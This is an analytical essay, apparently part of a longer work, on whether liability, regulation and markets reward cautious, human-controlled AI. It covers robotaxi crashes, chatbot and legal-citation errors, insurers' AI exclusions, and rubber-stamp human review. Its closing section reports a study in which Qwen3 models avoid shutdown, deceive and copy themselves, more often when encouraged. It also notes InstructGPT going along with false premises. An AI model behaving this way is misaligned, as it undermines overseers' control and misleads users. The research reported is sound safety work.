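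The suspension hurt Cruise more than that fine, which was trivial for a company into which GM had put more than $10 billion. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and for most of that time Cruise carried no paying passengers. In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Those reasons were commercial, but Cruise needed more time partly because it had lost a year, and Waymo had grown in its absence.

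The DMV might have treated Cruise more gently if Cruise's staff had described the dragging at the first meeting. A human driver caused the original accident, and regulators have tolerated serious mistakes from other companies. The episode is therefore good evidence that concealing a failure from a regulator can ruin a company, but weaker evidence that a crash rate four times Waymo's would have ruined Cruise by itself.

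### Uber's crash with a person at the wheel

In March 2018 an Uber test car supervised by a human safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that it made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, to step in.

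Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing. Uber resumed testing on a small scale elsewhere, and in December 2020 it handed its self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had cut demand for Uber's rides and the unit was still losing a lot of money, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to call safety only one factor.

Waymo, the cautious company, removed the driver altogether. It controls its cars by testing them before release, limiting where they may drive, assisting them remotely and withdrawing them when something goes wrong. In Chen and Shladover's comparison, cars with safety drivers crashed slightly more often than Waymo's driverless cars, though some of the supervised cars ran less mature software. If Waymo has won, its success is evidence that the market rewards predictable cars that the company can stop, and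 evidence against the idea that competition keeps a person in the loop.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its crash rates on a safety data page, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
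| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's counts come from federally required reports and include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. That assumption helps Waymo only slightly, since without it the human rate falls to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage is still 74%.

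Waymo's employees wrote most of this research, some of which has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Another objection is that Waymo's cars are safer because they are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a test of this, a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles made with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so the age of the vehicle explains little of the difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. This method can't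 measure how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with the other findings.

The data are most limited on deaths. About 1.3 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of average driving would result in only three or four deaths. Waymo would need far more miles to show a reliable difference. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The human benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo had problems.

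### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025. In May 2026, it suspended them in four areas because its cars were handling construction zones badly (SFist, 2026). The day before, it had halted all service in four southern cities where its cars had driven into floodwater. In June, it issued its sixth recall, covering nearly 4,000 cars, after its cars had entered closed construction zones 13 times (Popa, 2026). Waymo then returned to the freeways.

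Waymo had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, when its cars drove into a closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, it called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

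Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so it is putting a human back in the one setting where its cars proved unpredictable. At the end of the month, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. One recall concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled them to, a fault that a software update had already fixed.

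None of the 11 autumn incidents injured anyone or caused a collision, so they would not appear in Waymo's crash rates. The DMV acted because a road crew could have been hurt. This is a stricter standard than a court would apply, since a court would require that someone had been harmed.

The ban also complicates the view of Waymo as the careful company, because it suggests that a company that leads on safety can still hurry. Waymo had known about the problem with construction zones since the spring, but it returned to the freeways and made the same mistake. It was under pressure to grow. Waymo (2025) had said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. FutureSearch, which compiled the company's figures, found that Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides in March and was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November, although weekly driverless miles had risen by about half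 since the second quarter, to 6 million.

### Tesla and the driver who takes the blame

Tesla is the hardest of the four to fit into the argument. Most of its self-driving business is driver assistance, sold to car owners who have to watch the road and take over when needed. If they fail to do so, the owner normally bears legal responsibility first, whereas Waymo's cars have no driver to hold responsible. Tesla therefore bears a much smaller share of the cost of its crashes than Waymo does, and this alone would make it less cautious even if its managers cared just as much about safety.

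In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car ran through a junction in Key Largo while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury set the damages at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla therefore owed $243 million, nearly twice the full value of the harm. Tesla contested the verdict. Paying it in full would take roughly one average day's revenue.

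Regulators have put pressure on Tesla without stopping it. In October 2025 the federal road safety agency began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that their driver assistance had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights. That December a California judge found that Tesla had marketed the technology misleadingly and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the DMV gave Tesla time to change its wording first. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that Tesla's large share of crash reports reflects the size of its fleet more than its risk per mile, so the raw number of reports is not good evidence against the company.

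Safety concerns probably contributed little to the fall in Tesla's sales. The company delivered about 1.64 million cars in 2025, some 9% fewer than in 2024, but it also faced stronger Chinese rivals, the end of an American tax credit and anger at Elon Musk's politics. It's hard to find any effect of safety concerns in the sales figures.

In driverless taxis, however, Tesla is well behind. In the first half of 2026, its service ran only in Austin, and all but a few of its cars had a human safety monitor, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Tesla owners supervise the software in their own cars without pay and take most of the blame when it fails. In its own taxis, Tesla has to pay for supervision, and it kept paying because it would otherwise have had to bear the risk itself.

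### Did caution cause the success?

With only four companies, the safest would be the most successful one time in four even if success had nothing to do with safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also chose the cases, and others fit less well. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, had no scandal like Cruise's but closed in October 2022 because its backers no longer expected profits soon enough.

Money is the most obvious rival explanation. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and received California's first permit for testing without a safety driver in 2018, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). It raised another $16 billion in February 2026. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, put Waymo's revenue at the time at $355 million a year, so the funding round equaled about 45 years of revenue at that rate. Waymo has won market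 share, but it is still unclear whether it has a good business.

GM's $10 billion shows that money alone wasn't enough. But patient funding may explain both the caution and the success, since a company can expand slowly only if its owner will cover the losses in the meantime. A cautious start-up with two years of cash would have had to expand faster or close.

The technology is another common cause. Waymo's cars carry lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo also designed its system to drive without a person, and in August 2026 it dismissed the idea of gradually turning driver assistance into self-driving as a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). A system that drives better will crash less and spread faster even if no customer or regulator thinks about safety. The alignment tax here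 may be close to zero or negative, because avoiding crashes is part of what makes a taxi good.

The claim that a lack of caution made companies fall behind is well supported for Cruise. Its suspension came within weeks of the crash, stopped its business and let a rival grow 25-fold. The claim is plausible for Uber. Waymo's lead probably owes at least as much to money and engineering as to caution, though caution kept it from wasting them. Tesla has so far taken many risks without much harm to its car business.

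### Why unsafe driving was expensive

Cruise's losses were far greater than the harm it had done. In the inequality that decides whether control pays, a permit suspension therefore acts like a borne share well above 1. It also takes effect in days, while the Florida verdict against Tesla came six years after the crash. A company that expects to need more approvals has a reason to behave even before any suspension. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Waymo needed another California agency's approval to expand into Sacramento and San Diego.

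The threat depends on regulators being able to see the harm and trace it to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor note that TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, but harm from social media is much harder to see and trace. If a teenager becomes depressed, nobody can replay a recording to find the post that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people didn't think manufacturers were responsible for safety.

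Robotaxis also cause some less visible harm. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge pointed out that such delays rarely show up in the crash data that companies must report. A company can therefore improve its published record without fixing them. California has responded by directly requiring companies to keep their cars controllable. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a company's cars out of an area within two minutes. A company that ignores them may lose its permit.

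Requiring a permit gives a state little control over a company that can move elsewhere. When Uber refused to apply for a California testing permit in 2016, the DMV revoked its cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, as The Verge recounted in 2017. An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg there in 2018. Waymo would find it much harder to leave California, because the Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 55% of all its driverless miles.

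## Human review of AI decisions where companies are liable

A robotaxi company can lose its permit in a day, but most companies that use AI don't need one. If an airline's chatbot misleads a passenger, or an insurer's software refuses to cover a treatment, the customer bears the loss unless a court or regulator makes the company pay. A company that expects to pay has a reason to have a person check the AI's work first.

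### From an error to a reviewer

An error costs the company money only if the person harmed notices the loss, connects it to the company's system, and complains, and a court or regulator then decides that the company using the system should pay. The company, or the insurer that pays on its behalf, has a financial reason to demand human review only when all of this happens.

Suppose half of the people harmed notice, a fifth of those complain, and half of the complaints succeed. The company then pays for 5% of the harm. In the earlier example, a control that cost $18 per action prevented $40 of harm. If the company pays for only 5% of that harm, the control saves it $2, so the company drops the control. Legal fees and bad publicity raise the company's share, and punitive damages can take it above 100%, as they did for Tesla in Florida.

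### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known case is a small dispute between Air Canada and a passenger, Jake Moffatt. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon.

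In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called that "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

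Moffatt won on negligence, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced the relevant ones, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. The small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind courts.

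A ruling like this probably wouldn't lead an airline to put a person behind its chatbot. Suppose one answer in 1,000 costs a customer $650, or 65 cents per answer on average, and a person can check an answer for 40 cents. Even if the checker catches every mistake, review saves the airline money only if more than about 60% of misled customers get their money back, and few people would spend 15 months pursuing $650. Correcting what the chatbot says about bereavement fares is much cheaper, and an Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could make that correction. Liability gave Air Canada a reason to make its chatbot more predictable, but hardly any reason to add human review.

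### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Court filings offer a better test of whether liability makes people check AI output. Lawyers are responsible for the briefs they file, opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, and checking whether a cited case exists takes minutes.

Lawyers have nevertheless filed many invented citations. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The list had reached 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology vendor Vaquill. An earlier version of Charlotin's page listed 1,352. The count includes people who represented themselves, so it does not measure how many lawyers were sanctioned. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it also leaves out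 the wider use of AI in court filings, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. The number could rise even if lawyers were becoming more careful, because more of them use AI.

The penalties can be mild. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. If checking the citations would have taken two hours he could have billed at $300 each, skipping the check saved him $600. The fine alone would deter him only if he expected to be caught more than 60% of the time. The damage to his reputation probably matters more. Charlotin told AFP that such a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", though some still win because they were right about the law. A New York judge said the opposing party and the court also lose time and money, and a small fine doesn't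 repay them.

Lawyers who use specialised tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh and colleagues' finding that legal research systems which look up real documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. It also mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. American lawyers already had to sign their filings and vouch for them, but in these cases the person who signed hadn't read closely enough.

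### Software under the EU's new liability rules

The European Union is about to make it easier for people to claim against software makers. Its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that sells someone else's product under its own name also counts as a manufacturer.

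AI systems are hard for outsiders to inspect, and several of the new rules address this. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

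Suppose diagnostic software misses a tumour and a hospital doctor approves the result without looking properly. Under the Directive, a mistake by a third party such as the doctor does not reduce what the software's manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from others under national law, but it can't defend itself against the patient's claim by saying a person was supposed to check. This gives it a reason to improve the software and to design reviews that catch mistakes.

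The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used professionally. It does not cover money lost without any such damage, so it would not have helped Moffatt, and it would not help someone wrongly refused a loan by software. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves its agent's losses with the client. The client therefore pays for the agent's mistakes even though the bank chose how it works.

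European governments are also slow to adopt the rules. The deadline for writing the Directive into national law is 9 December 2026, but in late summer Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while twelve more countries had drafts. The European Commission made a separate proposal on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that when the European Parliament debated the subject in October 2026, Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability act, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough.

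### Insurers mostly exclude AI

An insured company's decision about review depends a good deal on how the insurer sets the premium. In the earlier example, a fully insured company with a flat premium saves nothing by paying $18 for a control, because the insurer gets the benefit. If the insurer takes $30 off the premium for each action the company controls, the company saves $12 after paying for the control. Insurers have long given similar discounts for buildings with sprinklers, and one might expect them to do the same for human review of AI.

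So far insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers and is unrelated to the standards body also known as ISO, made three exclusions for generative AI available. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that by April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents.

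A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force in 49 states by mid-year. This figure counts records, not policies, so it doesn't measure how many companies have lost cover. Companies that have lost it may struggle to replace it, since *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no "admitted" (state-approved) product for the purpose. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions are also spreading to policies that cover professional mistakes.

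An AI exclusion puts the loss back on the company, which ought to make a solvent company more careful. But many companies don't know they have lost cover. Other policies don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this may lead to disputes over claims. A company that wrongly thinks it is insured has no extra reason to pay for review.

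The broad exclusion doesn't reward review either. It depends on whether the harm arose from generative AI, and its published description contains no exception for output that a person checked. A company may therefore lose cover even if it reviews everything its model writes.

Insurers may not know which controls work. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to sell them evidence for pricing AI risk, says they are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it, and that standard cyber-security controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her explanation is plausible despite her commercial interest, because an insurer can't offer a sensible discount for human review without some idea of how many losses reviewers prevent.

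In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI insurance through Lloyd's of London that pays when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer wants a system it can predict, and its condition for cover concerns the system's performance. Public examples of insurers that require a human reviewer as a condition of cover are hard to find.

### Laws that require a person

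Legislators have sometimes required human review directly. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and regulators may inspect it.

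Insurers were denying about a quarter of claims in California in 2024, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The California Medical Association sponsored the bill to restrict insurers' use of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024). Doctors are unusually motivated advocates of human review because they have a professional interest in making coverage decisions themselves and because their patients' treatment is at stake.

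The law lets an insurer use software to approve a request in a second, but the insurer must pay a clinician to review the case before denying it. This makes denials slower and more expensive than approvals, which shifts the insurer's incentives in the patient's favour, provided the clinician really reads the file. The difference nearly disappears if the clinician just clicks through a list. In its guidance, the state sets no minimum time for a review and does not ask insurers to report how often clinicians disagree with the software.

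The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what a reviewer needs. Its *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, including those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. If the system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments may waive this two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although mistakes in these areas can be especially serious.

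None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. For AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the start date as 2 August 2028.

Regulators will then have to decide whether oversight is effective, which is harder than deciding whether it exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests don't easily handle such a requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find two more problems. The Act makes the system's provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias also depends on how the organisation using the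 system trains and manages its staff. Proving that a reviewer deferred too much to the system also requires knowing the right decision, and for a rejected job applicant there may be no agreed answer.

A company could partly address this by slipping cases with known errors into a reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Neither Article 14 nor the California guidance requires such a test.

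### Whether a person improves the decision

All these rules assume that a person and an AI together decide better than the AI alone. The largest body of evidence on this is discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone but did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, or about a quarter of a standard deviation).

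The average hides a large split. When people were better than the AI at the task, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this can happen:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

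Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. The bird watchers knew when to overrule the AI, while the people judging hotel reviews too often overruled it when it was right and accepted its answer when it was wrong. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is close to the kind of review intended in SB 1120 and Article 14.

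Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but newer systems give a similar result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and got 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the experimenters also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples themselves, so the agents may have misread some papers, but the agreement with the earlier study is reassuring.

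So a rule that requires human review may help while the AI makes worse decisions than the reviewer, but do harm once it makes better ones. As models improve, they will presumably outperform reviewers on more of the decisions these laws cover.

These results don't settle whether review is worth having, because the experiments measure average performance and a hospital may care much more about a few terrible errors. A pharmacist who wrongly rejects four correct prescriptions in 1,000 and stops one fatal dose lowers the system's accuracy, but nearly everybody would want to keep the pharmacist. A reviewer may also know things the software doesn't, for example because the patient has just phoned. Both studies found a lot of variation between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the task, so having a person check every decision the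 AI has already made may be one of the worse ways to involve people.

### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers can overrule a machine that is right, but in high-volume work they probably more often approve its mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier cite research that found automation bias in medicine, the military, hiring and public administration. The Patriot missile crews of 2003 are a military example.

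Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in experts by asking 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced got only about 20% right, and even the most experienced got about 45%. Most of the radiologists could have read these images properly, but they did much worse because they had seen a wrong answer first.

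That result suggests having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the AI's. This costs more because the reviewer must do the whole job on every case, and companies usually bought the AI to save that work. They are therefore likely to prefer the cheaper arrangement, in which the reviewer sees the AI's answer and approves it.

Warning people is not enough either, although Article 14 mostly requires awareness on this point. The AI Act also relies on interpretation tools. In the 2024 study, explanations and confidence levels from the AI did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 study, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but that analysis can't show that they caused the gains.

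### Who benefits from a weak reviewer

Weak review may be worse than none. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Green's more serious objection is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm to decide who gets bail or benefits can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. This promise makes the algorithm acceptable without improving it, and both the agency and the vendor can later blame the person.

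Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then reject the plan. This process would be slow and would delay some useful systems, and agencies also make plenty of bad decisions without algorithms. But if the evidence from experiments is roughly right, nobody should assume that oversight works just because a policy requires it.

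*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for a failure even after having little control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation they had rarely practised. In Tempe, prosecutors likewise charged the safety driver and not Uber.

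A company can therefore want a human reviewer without wanting human control. If a court treats the reviewer as the person who made the decision, the company can blame the reviewer. It loses this advantage if it gives the reviewer enough time and information to slow the work down. The EU's liability rule for third-party mistakes reduces this incentive, but only for manufacturers and only for the kinds of damage the Directive covers.

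### Doctors who sign denials

American lawsuits over health insurance allege almost exactly this kind of review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system that flagged claims to help them deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients in California then sued. Cigna said the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it handled routine claims after treatment, so nobody was refused care because of it.

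An insurer might want such a system because it still gets a doctor's decision on every file, at a much lower cost than careful review. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours of a doctor's time. At five minutes each, they take 25,000 hours. If a doctor costs $100 an hour, the quick reviews cost $10,000 and the careful ones $2.5 million.

In November 2023, plaintiffs accused UnitedHealthcare of using an algorithm to deny care that elderly patients needed after leaving hospital. They alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That isn't the algorithm's error rate, because patients are more likely to appeal denials that look wrong. UnitedHealth said that the tool only guided its staff and did not make coverage decisions. However, the news site STAT had reported that managers told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted.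 If that is true, employees who saw that a prediction was wrong had very little power to depart from it. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs keep arguing that the insurer had broken its contracts.

Patients appeal fewer than 0.2% of denials, according to West Hawaii Today. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials and 10,000 of them are wrong. Fewer than 200 patients would appeal, so even if every appeal succeeded, the insurer would correct less than 2% of its mistakes and keep the money it should have paid on the rest. A careful review would find most of the 10,000, but the insurer would have to pay a doctor for the review and also pay for the treatments.

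### When a signature is the cheapest answer

A company can respond to liability by paying for a proper review, by paying for a signature, or by doing neither, and the choice depends on what a court or regulator accepts. Suppose one decision in 100 is wrong and each wrong decision does $10,000 of harm, so the average harm is $100 per decision. A proper review costs $25 and catches 80% of the errors. A signature costs $1 and catches none. The company's cost per decision, including what it pays for harm, is then:

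| What the law does | No review | Signature | Proper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the company pay for all the harm | $100 | $101 | $45 |
| Makes it pay for a fifth of the harm | $20 | $21 | $29 |
| Makes it pay for all the harm unless a person signed | $100 | $1 | $25 |

Proper review is the cheapest choice for the company only in the first row. If most victims never claim, no review is cheapest. If the law accepts a signature as a defence, the company pays someone to sign off on decisions without properly reviewing them, and the public is no safer than before the law. Raising damages doesn't help in this third case, because the signature protects the company however large the damages are.

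Liability is therefore most likely to lead to real control if victims can discover the harm and the company has to pay whether or not a person approved the decision. Even then, the company may spend the money on something other than human review. If the AI is already better than the available reviewers, testing it more thoroughly or limiting what it may decide will prevent more harm per dollar, and a rule requiring human review may push the company towards the less effective option.

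If legislators still want a human reviewer, perhaps because they think somebody should answer for a refusal of medical care, they need to consider the conditions the reviewer works under. Reviewers have at least a chance of catching mistakes if they have a few minutes per case, see information other than the machine's answer and aren't penalized for disagreeing. An inspector can check most of this from a company's records by looking at how long reviews take and how often they change the result. If a doctor agrees with the software 300,000 times in a row, the software might be excellent, but the insurer should have to show that it is.

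## AI assistants: whether customers pay for reliability

Courts and regulators will never hear about most of the mistakes that AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude make. A wrong figure in a sales report mainly hurts the person who asked for it, who can switch to another assistant in minutes. The market for assistants is therefore a good test of whether customers reward controllable AI when the law gives them almost no help.

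### InstructGPT and training from human feedback

Early language models were hard to sell because they often didn't do what people asked. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, to continue text from the internet. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments, as a web page listing such assignments might.

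Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI fixed this. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

1. Forty contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
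3. The language model answered further prompts from customers, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

Paid contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summaries, where the answer should use only the text supplied. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. This was a good deal for a company that sells answers, although the contractors were not customers spending their own money.

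The training also made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would give people a reason to use unaligned models. They reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the third step. The revised model beat GPT-3 on one of the affected tests but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. The contractors liked the revised model as much as the earlier version.

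InstructGPT was much more steerable than GPT-3, but it wasn't always safer. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no less without that request. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It also tended to go along with mistaken users. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, but added that there was no hard evidence for them.

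### Whether capable models are easier to steer

Ouyang and colleagues stressed that making a model bigger does not in itself make it better at following instructions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) examined size and tuning together in small and large versions of Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The test used 76 scenarios designed to lead a model to avoid shutdown, deceive people or copy itself. Each prompt ended with a short instruction that either encouraged or forbade such behaviour, and another AI model judged the answers.

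| Qwen3 version | Bad behaviour when encouraged | Bad behaviour when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untuned | 66% | 24% |
| 30 billion, untuned | 60% | 25% |
| 4 billion, tuned to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| 30 billion, tuned to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |

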